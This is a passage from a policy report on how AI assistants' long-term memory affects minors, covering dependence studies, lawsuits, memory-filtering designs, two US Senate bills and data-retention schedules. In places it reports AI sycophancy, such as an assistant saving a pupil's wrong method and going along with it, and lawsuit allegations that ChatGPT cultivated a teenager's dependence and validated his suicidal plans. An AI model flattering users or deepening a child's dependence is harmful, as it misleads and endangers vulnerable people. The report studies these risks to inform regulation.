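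Data minimisation favours a short note over a full chat because the note contains less personal data, but the note may also be less accurate. If a pupil insists on a wrong method for simultaneous equations, the assistant could save the error as a preference and go along with it the next week. An assessor should compare a sample of notes with the chats they came from. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) offers a further test of whether an assistant uses retrieved memories when it should and ignores or updates them when necessary.

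### Emotional dependence among minors

Studies of emotional dependence include minors, but they can't separate the effect of memory from that of everything else that makes a chatbot attractive. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts came from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Many of these teenagers had started using the app for creative play or support. Some described strong attachment, withdrawal and relapse, along with lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships.

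The study can't show how common dependence is, because people who post about a problem are not a representative sample of users. It also concerns role-play characters, which differ a good deal from a homework assistant. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorted teen-relevant Reddit discussions into 53 topics and linked memory, among other things, to emotional attachment, but it too relies on what users chose to write.

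The 14-year-old's age group may be more exposed. *I am here for you* (2025) cites research in which adolescents under 15 sometimes described chatbots as friends similar to their human ones. It also notes that young people who have supportive conversations with chatbots tend to report more loneliness, though lonely children may be more likely to seek such conversations.

*Privacy Risks for Underaged User Groups in LLM-based Conversational Agent Interactions*, a review by Maidhof, del Val and Such, describes an earlier experiment in which 11- to 14-year-olds often disclosed more when a chatbot displayed emotions. That chatbot was far simpler than today's assistants.

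Together, these findings suggest how memory could make dependence worse. An assistant that has saved "lonely, seeks reassurance" may adopt a warmer tone, the child may then disclose more, and the assistant saves that as well. None of these studies measured such a loop. The possibility is still enough to rule the note out for a homework assistant, because the note doesn't help with homework and so has no benefit to weigh against the risk. The provider of a companion app could claim a benefit, but should have to show that the loop doesn't occur.

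### What the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths allege

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a teenager's death. Their complaints contain allegations, which a regulator shouldn't cite as findings about memory.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with schoolwork. The parents allege that ChatGPT ingratiated itself into his life over several months, then validated and encouraged his suicidal plans, according to Tech Justice Law (2025), a litigation and advocacy organisation that announced the suit. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quotes their claim that ChatGPT was "cultivating a relationship with Adam" while drawing him away from the people who could support him. In October 2025 the parents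 added an allegation that OpenAI had relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before he died, Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME.

The alleged relationship lasted for months, so it matters where its continuity came from. ChatGPT began to draw on all past conversations only on 10 April 2025, the month of Adam's death, so that feature can have played little part. Saved memories were available for most of the period, but a single long chat can also provide continuity without any long-term memory. These two sources need different remedies, because switching memory off doesn't remove the continuity within a long chat. The account's records, including the dates of any saved notes, would be the best evidence of which source shaped the answers.

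OpenAI first expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. After the parents amended their complaint, the company told Futurism that minors "deserve strong protections" and listed some: crisis hotlines, a switch to safer models for sensitive conversations, and reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Anyone citing the case can check its current stage on the San Francisco court's docket, under number CGC-25-628528.

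A newer suit concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into months of philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The October announcement by Tech Justice Law (2026) contains no allegation about memory. The organisation expects the suit to join a group of coordinated California cases against OpenAI.

Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI builds dependency. Those claims are also untested.

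Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that in an earlier case, a judge let most of a family's claims against Character.AI proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbot's output. The family still had to prove its case, and the ruling did not decide what had caused the death.

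### Designs that store less

A company can try to solve these problems at the point of reuse, by giving the assistant only the notes that fit the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this by setting a minimum similarity between note and question. The strictest setting reduced leakage failures from 50% to zero and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. Using a second model to choose the notes raised those failures less, but leakage fell only to 31% and sycophancy hardly changed. Pulipaka and colleagues concluded that the most effective protection is to keep inappropriate memories from being stored or reused indiscriminately.

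#### Category filters and expiry dates

Xu and colleagues built Fence, a system that screens messages before anything reaches memory. They asked 146 adults what they had told an assistant and later wanted it to forget, and sorted the resulting 179 incidents into 15 categories, including health, family matters and emotionally vulnerable disclosures. Fence checks each message against these categories, all of which are on by default. If a message matches one, the assistant can still use the information in the current conversation, but nothing from that conversation enters memory.

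Fence would block the 14-year-old's panic attack, the parents' separation and any mention of loneliness, which matches the results of the necessity test. But it excludes whole conversations. The child mentioned simultaneous equations, dyslexia and the panic attack in a single message, so the assistant would also lose the maths topic and the request for short steps unless the child overrode the filter. A homework assistant's filter should work on individual facts instead.

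The classifier also makes mistakes. On 1,300 test messages, a model small enough to run locally caught 82% of the category matches, and Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 94%. About a third of each model's reported matches were wrong. Missing a health disclosure is usually worse for a child than losing a maths note, so a provider should accept some false alarms.

In the user study, the 15 adults found Fence easier to understand and more trustworthy than ordinary memory controls. Only three of them found the ordinary memory settings without help, which suggests that a design relying on 14-year-olds to delete stored memories afterwards may work poorly. No minors took part in the survey or the user study.

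An expiry date suits items that are useful only for a limited time. Fence deletes a protected chat after 24 hours unless the user changes the period. A homework assistant could set an expiry date when it writes each note, such as the end of term for a note on the current maths topic. On that date, the assistant has to delete the note, not just rewrite it in the past tense. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse before then, so it can't replace the filter.

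#### On-device storage and separate private values

Two other designs keep sensitive details but limit access to them. In *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a small model on the user's device finds private details before a message is sent. The device replaces each detail with a label for its type, such as "email 1", and stores the real value locally. The provider's servers work with the labels, and the device puts the real values back into the answer.

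In tests with three memory systems, this reduced accuracy on questions about the user by at most 1.6 percentage points, while blanking out the details reduced it by 8 to 42 points. However, the best version of the detector found only about 87% of the private information in the researchers' own benchmark of invented users, with partial credit for near matches. Most of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops memory systems, or the device maker HONOR, so an independent test would be valuable.

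MemPrivacy also leaves habits, preferences and "non-diagnostic self-descriptions" unmasked, so a child's statement about feeling lonely would probably reach the provider in plain text. Even when a health detail is masked, its label shows that the child has mentioned a health matter.

*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes SP-Mem, a system that keeps a masked or more general version of each private detail in searchable memory and the exact value in a protected store. When a question arrives, the system determines whether the task needs the exact value and, if so, asks the user's permission to retrieve it.

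The researchers tested SP-Mem with 100 invented users and 5,400 questions. When a question needed only the user's preferences, an assistant with the full chat history revealed unnecessary private values in 16% of its answers, compared with 0.33% for SP-Mem. When users refused permission, exact values still appeared in just over 1% of answers.

These figures count only exact values. An answer that vaguely referred to a child's anxiety would pass the test, even if the question was about graphs. The invented users were all adults, and the 37 types of private information don't include a parent's separation or a feeling of loneliness. A provider would have to add such types before using the system for minors.

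Both designs still keep the private value, either on the child's device or in the protected store. They are useful for details that have passed the necessity test, such as an email address the child wants to reuse in a form. A company that moves the note about the panic attack somewhere safer still has to explain why it kept the note.

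## Choosing the memory default and who may change it

Under the necessity test, an assistant may offer to save only a few notes about the 14-year-old, such as the current maths topic and an instruction to use short steps. Someone must still decide whether memory is on by default, and whether the child, a parent or nobody can change that setting. Two US Senate bills address both questions in detail but give parents very different powers.

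### Four possible defaults

Suppose the 14-year-old works on graphs one Monday and comes back the next Monday. Nobody has touched a setting in between.

| Default | What the assistant can use a week later | Who may change it | Closest rule or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long-term memory for minors | Nothing | Nobody | New York's law, for personal matters only |
| Memory limited to a session | Nothing | Nobody, or a parent within limits | The Youth AI Privacy Act |
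| Off until a parent or teenager turns it on | Nothing | The parent, the teenager or both | California from July 2027; the UK Children's Code |
| On with an opt-out | Saved notes, old chats and any profile | The teenager, and sometimes a linked parent | ChatGPT in the United States |

A ban on long-term memory for minors would be the easiest option to audit, because an auditor could tell the assistant something in one chat and check whether it comes up in the next. A ban would also stop the assistant from defining a child by one panic attack or letting one lonely remark set the tone of later chats. But the 14-year-old would have to ask for short steps again every evening, and a ban wouldn't cover a single chat that a child keeps open for months. New York comes closest to this option, although an assistant there could probably still remember the graphs.

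A session limit can deal with the long chat, because the time runs out whether or not the child opens a new chat. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposes such a limit in the Youth AI Privacy Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, and more than a dozen partner organisations urged the Senate Commerce Committee to vote for the bill in *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026). But a session limit treats all information alike, so the maths topic, which would be useful for weeks, becomes unusable at the same moment as information about the panic attack.

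If memory is off by default, children who benefit from it can still have it turned on, and the company can ask permission to save each note. Much depends on how the company asks. An assistant could suggest turning memory on just after a child has confided in it, and repeat the suggestion every week. If one switch covers saved memories, history recall and inferred profiles, a child who turns it on for help with equations also agrees to the profile. Legislators must also decide whose agreement counts, and most of the American dispute is about that.

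Memory that is on from the start helps children whose families never look at the settings, some of whom would benefit a great deal. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposes both Senate bills. It argues that parents should remain in charge through the tools they already have (Casper, 2026, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills*). In ChatGPT, those tools start with memory on, so doing nothing counts as agreeing to it. But most adults in Xu and colleagues' study needed help to find such settings, so a parent's inaction is poor evidence of agreement. Memory that is on from the start is therefore the hardest of the four defaults to defend for minors.

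### How the Youth AI Privacy Act defines a session

Markey's bill, introduced in March 2026, directed the FTC to decide how long a chatbot could use a minor's data. The committee instead considered a substitute amendment, which replaces the bill's entire text. This version, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act*, sets those time limits itself.

The substitute applies when a company knows that a user is under 18. The company may then use the minor's personal data to shape an answer only if the data is in the context window and the company collected it during the current session. A session starts with the minor's first message after the previous session ends. It ends 12 hours after the minor's latest message or three days after the session began, whichever comes first. Notifications and other activity by the chatbot don't extend it.

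If the 14-year-old sends a first message on Monday at 16:00 and a last one that evening at 21:00, the session ends 12 hours later, on Tuesday at 09:00. If the child never leaves a 12-hour gap between messages, the session still ends on Thursday at 16:00, even in the middle of a conversation. The assistant can then no longer use anything from the session, including a message sent five minutes earlier.

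Most pupils would never reach the three-day limit. A child who does homework with the assistant from 16:00 to 17:00 every day loses the session at 05:00 the next morning, so the assistant starts over each afternoon. A child who sends messages late at night and again before school can keep a session going for up to three days. The rule therefore allows the heaviest users the longest sessions, although Markey's reason for it is that long, personalised interactions can deepen a child's attachment. A separate limit for each piece of information would treat the two children alike.

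A parent may lengthen the session after giving verifiable parental consent. The parent can choose a longer period of inactivity, a longer overall period of up to 30 days, or presumably both. The substitute attaches several conditions:

- The choice must be separate from accepting the terms of service, and the company may not preselect it or make it a condition of using the chatbot.
- The company must first explain that longer use may increase privacy and safety risks, and that safeguards may weaken in long or highly personalised conversations.
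- The control must offer a range of periods, not just a single option that removes the limits.
- Reversing the choice must take no more steps than making it.

Only a parent can lengthen the session, even for a 17-year-old. The substitute doesn't specify who may reverse that choice, so a company could let the teenager reverse it alone. It also gives parents no right to read the conversations, so a parent can allow more memory without seeing what the child has typed.

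### Whether a week-long school project can continue

Suppose a teacher sets a project on Monday that is due the following Tuesday. The 14-year-old starts it with the assistant at 16:00 that Monday, works after school until 17:00 each day through Friday, and returns at 16:00 the next Monday to finish.

Under the default, the assistant loses the project every night. If a parent lengthens only the overall period to 30 days, nothing changes, because 12 hours of inactivity still end the session. If the parent lengthens only the inactivity period, the session ends on Thursday. The parent would have to make the inactivity period longer than 71 hours, the gap between Friday at 17:00 and Monday at 16:00, and the overall period longer than seven days. A company that offered a "30 days" setting but changed only one period would mislead most parents.

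The child can also continue without a parent by pasting in last week's notes or uploading the draft again. The company has then collected that material in the current session, so the assistant may use it. A button that reloads the whole old chat is a harder case because, although the child has asked for it, the text comes from the company's own store, and the substitute prohibits indirect as well as direct use. A safer design would let the child select which passages to bring forward and leave out last week's remark about the panic attack.

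The same problem arises when a chat stays open on the screen after the session ends. The child can still see Monday's messages, but the assistant is not allowed to use them. Unless the app marks where the assistant's memory now begins, the child will probably think the assistant is broken.

### Whether the limit covers storage, age and self-harm

The limit in the substitute restricts what a company may use to shape an answer. The substitute contains no explicit duty to delete anything, so a company could comply while keeping the full conversation log. Press reports, however, described the limit as a restriction on how long companies retain data.

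Another provision, which might reach further, lets a company process what a minor types only to produce permitted answers or to identify and address risks of harm to users. The definition of "process" covers any operation on personal data, and its examples include organising and analysing but not storage. If a court decided that storage counts, a company would have no clear permission to keep a child's chat history after a session ended. But the substitute also requires a company to remind minors that they are talking to AI when they resume a conversation after 24 hours away. That reminder makes little sense unless old chats remain available after the default session ends, so the better reading is that the company may keep the chat history but not draw on it. The bill would set no deletion date for the 14-year-old's chats, though COPPA's ban on indefinite retention would still protect an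 11-year-old.

The wording causes more trouble with a stored age. A date of birth from registration is personal data that the company collected before the current session, so the text literally forbids using it to apply stricter content filters, because that affects the answers. A court would probably avoid that result, because the bill's protections depend on the company treating known minors differently. The same argument wouldn't protect a child's saved instruction to use short steps, because it is linked to the child's account and no other part of the bill depends on it. The child would have to repeat it in every session.

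An earlier sign of self-harm is the most serious case. The substitute's limits on training and on processing messages have exceptions for identifying and addressing risks of harm, but its limit on shaping answers does not. If the 14-year-old mentioned suicidal thoughts last week, the company could probably analyse that message for risk or have trained staff review it, but on a literal reading it could not let the message change how the assistant responds today. OpenAI's safety summaries let earlier messages change later responses, so they would face the same difficulty as under New York's law.

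A drafter could solve both problems by adding an exception for the user's age group and for short safety records. The exception would need limits, such as a list of dangers and an end date. Otherwise, a company could relabel an ordinary profile as a safety record.

Parents' choices do not affect the ban on profiling. The substitute forbids companies to process a known minor's data to classify the minor's personality or behaviour. A label such as "Lonely, seeks reassurance" would therefore probably be unlawful even on the evening the child typed the messages it was based on.

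### What the committee changed and where the bills stand

The Commerce Committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act on 5 August 2026, in a vote that Senator Markey's office (2026) described as unanimous. Before that vote, the committee adopted an amendment from its chairman, Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, to remove the 30-day maximum on memory and a provision for automatic deletion by default. The amendment passed 15–13 along party lines, according to LaCasse in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*. Markey was willing to let parents extend memory to at most 30 days.

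Casper reported that the 30-day cap survived, but the official record supports LaCasse. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists "Cruz 1, as modified" among the adopted amendments. It is less certain what remains of the default. In the debate, Cruz accepted that a default period "makes sense" but wanted parents to be able to choose a different one or opt out of automatic deletion. The most likely result is a short default session that parents can extend without an upper limit. Anyone relying on the bill will need to check this against the text the committee reported to the Senate.

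If there is no upper limit, the timing of consent matters more. A parent who agreed to unlimited memory when a child was 12 might not think about it again until the child was 17. Australia's draft code avoids this by limiting consent to 12 months. The committee also removed parents' right to sue companies that break the rules, as EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes. Under the substitute, the FTC and state attorneys general could still enforce the rules.

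The committee approved the CHATBOT Act by voice vote on the same day. Neither bill is law. The House of Representatives passed its own package of online safety bills in the summer, and *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) described the Senate bills' prospects in the House as uncertain. In mid-November, senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). An assessor should check the final defence bill for provisions from either act.

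### Family accounts under the CHATBOT Act

Cruz and Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, lead the CHATBOT Act, which gives parents far more control than Markey's bill. The details here come from the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), the text introduced on 28 April. The committee later approved a substitute with two further amendments, so the wording may have changed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* still lists the main elements: family accounts, parental consent for teenagers and the most protective settings by default.

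Under the bill as introduced, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account. The 14-year-old would need a parent's verifiable consent to open an ordinary account, and the parent could choose a family account instead. Companies would have to close a teenager's existing account if no parent consented.

The bill covers services whose main function is an open-ended chatbot, such as ChatGPT, but not products limited to education. A maths tutoring product could therefore remember the 14-year-old's errors without following these rules, while a general-purpose assistant giving the same help would have to follow them.

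#### What "most protective" means for memory

In a family account, the parent decides how many messages, or how long a period, the chatbot may draw on. Once that limit is reached, the company must delete the information from any memory the chatbot uses to generate answers. This requirement is stronger than Markey's limit, which only stops the chatbot from using the information.

The bill is much vaguer about the default. A company must offer several preset memory options and start with the most protective one, but the bill doesn't define that option. A company offering seven days, 30 days and a year could start with seven days, while one offering 90 days, a year and "until deleted" could start with 90 days. Both could plausibly argue that they had complied. Limiting memory to a single message would protect privacy most, but no conversation could work that way, and according to the Senate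 Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* summary, the memory limits won't affect how the chatbot functions. A regulator could settle this by requiring every company to offer an option that limits memory to the current chat and to make it the default.

Both remembering and forgetting can be called protective. A company might argue that an assistant protects a child better if it remembers the child's earlier suicidal statements. That is a good argument for keeping a separate safety record, but it shouldn't determine how long the assistant remembers everything else.

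The introduced text also has a gap for teenagers without a family account. It fixes their settings at the most protective level, but this covers only the paragraph on time limits, rewards, notifications and similar features, and the memory limit is in the next paragraph. The committee's summary includes memory limits among the safeguards and describes the safeguards as fixed for these teenagers, so the sponsors probably meant to include memory. A company could still argue from the bill's wording that a 14-year-old's ordinary account has no memory limit.

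#### What parents could read

A family account must give the parent "a full record of the conversations and activity" and tools to monitor and analyse that record at scale. The company has to keep the record in order to provide it, so it could go on storing all the child's messages for months even if a parent limited the assistant's memory to a day.

Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, warns that this would create a permanent, central store of teenagers' conversations that would attract hackers and people in legal disputes. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. The bill as introduced doesn't use the word "permanent", and COPPA would still require an end date for keeping the records of children under 13. But the bill doesn't limit how long the company keeps teenagers' records, so Mullin's concern is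 reasonable.

The analysis tools could also recreate the profile that a memory rule had kept out of the assistant. If a company summarises six months of a child's chats for a parent, the summary might well include "lonely, seeks reassurance". That inference would be no more reliable than if the assistant had stored it, and the parent might act on it.

| Question | Youth AI Privacy Act, Markey's substitute | CHATBOT Act, as introduced |
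|---|---|---|
| Does a teenager need a parent's consent to use the chatbot? | No | Yes |
| What is the memory default? | The current session | The strictest option the company offers, in family accounts |
| Who may lengthen memory? | A parent | A parent with a family account |
| Is there an upper limit? | 30 days, which the committee appears to have removed | No |
| Can a parent read the chats? | The bill creates no such right | Yes, through a family account |
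| Must the company delete anything? | No explicit duty | Yes, from the memory used for answers, once the parent's limit runs out |

### The case for letting parents decide

Parents usually know more than a company or a legislator about what their child needs. At the committee's debate, Cruz gave the example of language learning, where a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions could be more useful. Liu reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory posed risks to children. Both are probably right, since an assistant can help a child learn Spanish by remembering which verbs the child gets wrong, without keeping an unlimited record of the child's life.

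The CHATBOT Act has support from groups that often disagree, including the American Federation of Teachers and Concerned Women for America's lobbying arm. AASA, which represents school superintendents, generally supports the act but will not formally endorse it until the full Senate votes, according to its *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids’ Online Safety Legislation* (2026). AASA has taken no position on Markey's bill.

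The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also wants parents to make these choices, but through more targeted safeguards. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), ITIF argues that a feature that harms one child may be valuable for another, so legislation should give parents easy tools to tailor a chatbot to their child. It contrasts an educational companion that celebrates a good test result with one that becomes "sad" when a child doesn't log in. Colorado bans rewards at unpredictable intervals, whereas ITIF would prefer parental controls designed to reduce the risk.

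ITIF's argument about rewards partly applies to memory, because some children benefit more than others when an assistant remembers their mistakes. But the largest differences are between kinds of information, such as a record of algebra errors and a note about loneliness. A rule can treat these differently without asking millions of parents to do so for each account.

Parental controls also protect only the children whose parents use them. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that bereaved families who lobbied Congress objected to proposals that "place most of the burdens on kids and parents". They didn't name the CHATBOT Act, but they objected the day after it was introduced, and they favoured a bill with criminal penalties for companies that expose minors to sexual content through chatbots. Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox* reports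 that EPIC and the advocacy group Public Knowledge praised Markey's bill for holding companies responsible for safe design instead of leaving the whole burden to parents.

This criticism applies less to the CHATBOT Act than to ChatGPT's present controls, because the bill requires protective settings before a parent does anything. It applies fully to a system where memory is on by default, because parents who don't know the setting exists can't change it. If memory is off by default, parents who know that their child would benefit can still turn it on, so ITIF's case for flexible controls is compatible with that default.

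The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects to both fixed defaults and family accounts. In *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, it argues that the bill would lock services into rigid design standards and require them to collect more sensitive data. The objection to fixed settings has some merit for older teenagers. Under the bill as introduced, a 17-year-old without a family account couldn't change the fixed settings, and a parent would have to create a family account before changing them.

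### The teenager's own privacy

Parents' wishes and children's privacy often coincide, as when a parent turns memory off and the company has less data to use. They conflict when the parent can read what the child has typed. Mullin points out that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book or search Wikipedia, and that families have very different expectations for children of 8, 13 and 17. The CHATBOT Act would require companies to build the same monitoring system for all these ages.

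Parental access could considerably change what children ask. If the 14-year-old knows that a parent can read every chat, the child will keep asking about graphs but may stop asking about the panic attack. Some parents would see that as a gain, because they would rather the child came to them. But a child who is too embarrassed to tell a parent may then tell nobody. If the child doesn't know about the access, the company has misled the child about who can read the chats. Britain's Children's Code requires companies to show children when monitoring is active, but the family account provisions in the CHATBOT Act, as introduced, do not.

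Parents have a strong claim to know about an immediate danger. Cruz told the committee that companies would have to refer suicidal children and teenagers to crisis resources, and notify their parents if they are connected to a family account. Such an alert can be short and limited to that danger, without giving the parent a searchable record of everything else the child has typed.

#### When telling a parent is dangerous

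Some children ask for help because of a parent, and it may not be safe to alert that parent or show them a full record. The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, would require a company that knows a user is a teenager to notify a parent directly when the teenager tries to open an account. A 15-year-old looking for advice about a violent father could set off that notice before mentioning him.

Closing an account could also expose a teenager's older chats to a parent. For 90 days afterwards, the company must give a copy of the data to the user "or parent of such user" on request, as far as technically feasible. A parent who refused consent could therefore ask for conversations from before the law took effect, when the teenager had no reason to expect a parent to read them. The data provision needs at least an exception for these chats.

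The 14-year-old's case shows that disclosure can cause harm even when a family isn't violent. The child has told the assistant about the parents' separation, probably including things about each parent that the child wouldn't tell the other. If one parent controls the family account, that parent can read all of it and might use it in a custody dispute. Mullin lists family disputes and civil litigants among the risks of a stored record.

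The exception in Australia's draft code for children who seek support in connection with a parent is a useful starting point. But a chatbot provider can't reliably tell which homes are dangerous, and asking a child to prove that theirs is would be cruel. It is safer to give parents powers that don't reveal conversations, such as switching memory off, shortening how long it lasts or approving a longer period. If a company also has to send danger alerts, it needs somewhere else to send them, such as a crisis service, when the child has named the parent as the danger.

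### Equal protection for every user

The EFF opposes both bills and wants privacy protections that don't single out minors. In *The Youth AI Privacy Act’s Privacy Paradox*, Daly (2026) criticises "kids-only privacy rules" and argues that Markey's bill would lead to more data collection. In *Tomorrow’s U.S. Senate Vote*, McKinney (2026) argues against four internet bills together, including both chatbot bills, and calls them censorious and invasive of privacy.

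Under both bills, companies don't have to collect or verify users' ages. But the bills apply when a company's knowledge that a user is a minor is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", a wider test than the actual knowledge that COPPA requires for general-audience services. Mullin expects companies to respond to this uncertainty with identity checks or facial scans. This is plausible, since OpenAI already analyses adults' accounts to find minors.

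Age-based duties can also push minors out of the protected group. Mullin attributes the usual minimum age of 13 partly to the difficulty of complying with COPPA. If teenagers needed a parent's consent, some companies might exclude them too, and some teenagers would register as adults. Those teenagers would then get the adult memory default, which is currently on.

Other groups share part of the EFF's position. Liu reports that the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner organisations criticised the Senate package for not setting enforceable AI rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data for all ages. A July draft of the People-First Chatbot Bill, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), is one example of broader rules. It would require chatbot providers to maintain a data security programme and forbid them to retaliate against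 users for accessing their own chat logs. EPIC supports Markey's bill and has also written a model bill of this kind, so the two approaches may be compatible.

Supporters of rules for minors can reply that children are more likely to confide in a chatbot without understanding what happens to the information. This argument appears in the findings of Markey's substitute. They can add that a bill for minors has passed a Senate committee and a general privacy law has not, so waiting for a general law could leave today's teenagers unprotected until they are adults.

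The EFF's argument is strongest on the default setting. If memory is off by default for everyone, a 14-year-old who registered as 19 gets the same protection as one who gave their real age. Adults lose very little, because they can turn memory on in a few seconds.

Age still matters when a user wants to change the setting. An adult needs nobody's permission, but a 14-year-old with the same freedom could turn on a full profile with one tap. A company can check age less often by separating memory functions by risk. Any user could save a maths topic or an instruction to use short steps, with an end date, since these notes carry little risk at any age. The company would need to establish age only when a user asked for history recall or an inferred profile.

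## Setting time limits for conversation records

If the 14-year-old turns memory off, the assistant stops drawing on last month's conversation about the panic attack, but the chat stays in the conversation log, because the setting controls only what the assistant reuses. The provider needs the log for the chat history and may also use it for security, safety reviews and legal claims. OpenAI's 30-day deletion period starts only when the user deletes the chat. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that ChatGPT's controls let parents manage saved memories but not read chats, so a linked parent can't see what has built up in the log.

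A time limit lets a company delete old records without anyone having to remember them. To set one, the company needs a retention schedule that lists each store of personal data, its purpose, its time limit, the event that starts the time limit, and how the company deletes the copies.

### A schedule for the 14-year-old

The schedule below assumes that the child uses a general-purpose assistant for homework and has agreed to save the few notes that passed the necessity test. The periods are examples, and no law requires them.

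| Store | Purpose | Time limit | What starts the clock | How the provider clears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | Letting the child reread and continue chats | 90 days | The last message in that chat | Live copy within a day; backups expire 35 days later |
| Uploaded files | Answering the question they came with | 7 days | The upload | Same, including any text extracted from the file |
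| Search index for history recall | Finding old chats, if the child has turned recall on | Same as the chat | The chat's own clock | In the same operation as the chat |
| Note on the maths topic | Starting the next explanation in the right place | 8 weeks | The message behind the note | Deletion, with no rewritten version |
| Note to use short steps | Clearer explanations | 12 months, then ask again | The child's latest agreement | Same |
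| Notes on school year and busy evenings | Setting the level; planning homework | End of the school year or season | A fixed date | Same |
| Inferred profile | None | Not created | None | Immediate deletion of any existing profile |
| Safety record | Recognising danger that shows only across chats | 30 days | The latest sign of danger | Separate store; backups expire within 7 days |
| Reviewers' file on a possible alert | Showing what reviewers saw and whom they contacted | 90 days, or 7 if they found no danger | The reviewers' decision | Same as the safety record |
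| Security log | Finding attacks and faults | 30 days, without message text | The event | Automatic overwriting |

The starting event matters as much as the number of days. As with COPPA's retention limit, a time limit that restarts whenever the child uses the account or the system rewrites a note may never expire. The company should therefore store the date of the original message with every note and count from that date.

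A time limit that starts only when the user deletes something also fails when the company ends the service. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats a year ago, but their old chats remained in storage, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. A retention schedule needs to cover this event, for example by giving the child 30 days to download anything worth keeping before the company deletes the chats.

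Backups make the real retention period longer than the stated one. A backup is a copy of a whole database at one moment, and removing a single child's chat from every copy is slow and risky. Companies commonly let each backup expire and then overwrite it, which is reasonable if the cycle is short and the company uses backups only for recovery. The company also needs a list of deleted record numbers so that it can delete those records again after restoring a backup. Without that list, restoring a backup after a server failure in May could bring back a chat that the system had deleted in April.

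If the child sends the last message in a chat on 10 January 2027, the 90 days end on 10 April. The last backup containing the chat expires by about 15 May, roughly 125 days after the message. A privacy notice that mentions only the 90 days would mislead the family about how long the chat is kept.

The company should be able to defend each retention period with evidence. For the conversation log, it could count how often pupils reopen chats of different ages. If they almost never return to a chat after a month, 90 days is too long. If many return to old chats before summer exams, the company could let them mark a chat to keep until a date they choose.

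The log also contains things that the assistant may not save as memories. The child mentioned the panic attack in the same message as simultaneous equations, so both remain in the chat history for 90 days. The company could delete health-related chats sooner, but it would first have to label them, and the labels would reveal something about the child's health. Keeping every chat for only a short period avoids the need for labels, and the child can still delete a particular chat immediately.

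### Amazon's Alexa recordings

The FTC's case against Amazon tested several common excuses for keeping children's data. The FTC and the Justice Department announced the case and a settlement on 31 May 2023. EPIC (2023) reports that more than 800,000 children had their own profiles on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and that the company kept their voice recordings even when a profile was inactive. Privacy and consumer groups had asked the FTC to investigate in 2019.

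The complaint alleged that Amazon kept the recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion, and didn't fully comply even then. The FTC explains that Amazon deleted files from some databases but kept them in others, where it could still use them for its own purposes. In some cases Amazon deleted a recording but kept the written transcript. For an AI assistant, the equivalent would be deleting a chat but keeping the note or search index made from it.

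Amazon said it kept recordings to respond to voice commands, let parents review them, and improve speech recognition. In its public response, it added that it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching the children's service, obtained verifiable parental consent, and let parents choose how long it kept recordings or choose not to have them kept at all.

Those controls were useful, but they don't resolve the complaint. A parent who never opened the settings had not chosen indefinite storage, and a deletion button does little if copies survive elsewhere. The work of improving speech recognition also never ends, so it could justify keeping any recording forever. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya rejected that reasoning in a statement on the settlement, arguing that a company's wish to improve its algorithms does not override a legal ban on indefinite retention.

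Amazon paid a $25 million civil penalty. Tech.co's *Amazon Hit With $25m Fine Over How it Handles Children's Data* dates the court order to 19 July. The Missouri radio station KTTN reported that the order requires Amazon to identify and delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them, and to tell parents about the change. Amazon must also explain its retention and deletion practices to users, according to the Justice Department. According to the FTC, Amazon may not train algorithms with certain recordings it had to delete.

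The 18-month period is a term in one company's settlement and applies to inactive profiles, so a chatbot provider shouldn't treat it as generally lawful. It doesn't determine how long a company may keep an old recording from a child who still uses the device.

### Edmodo and later cases

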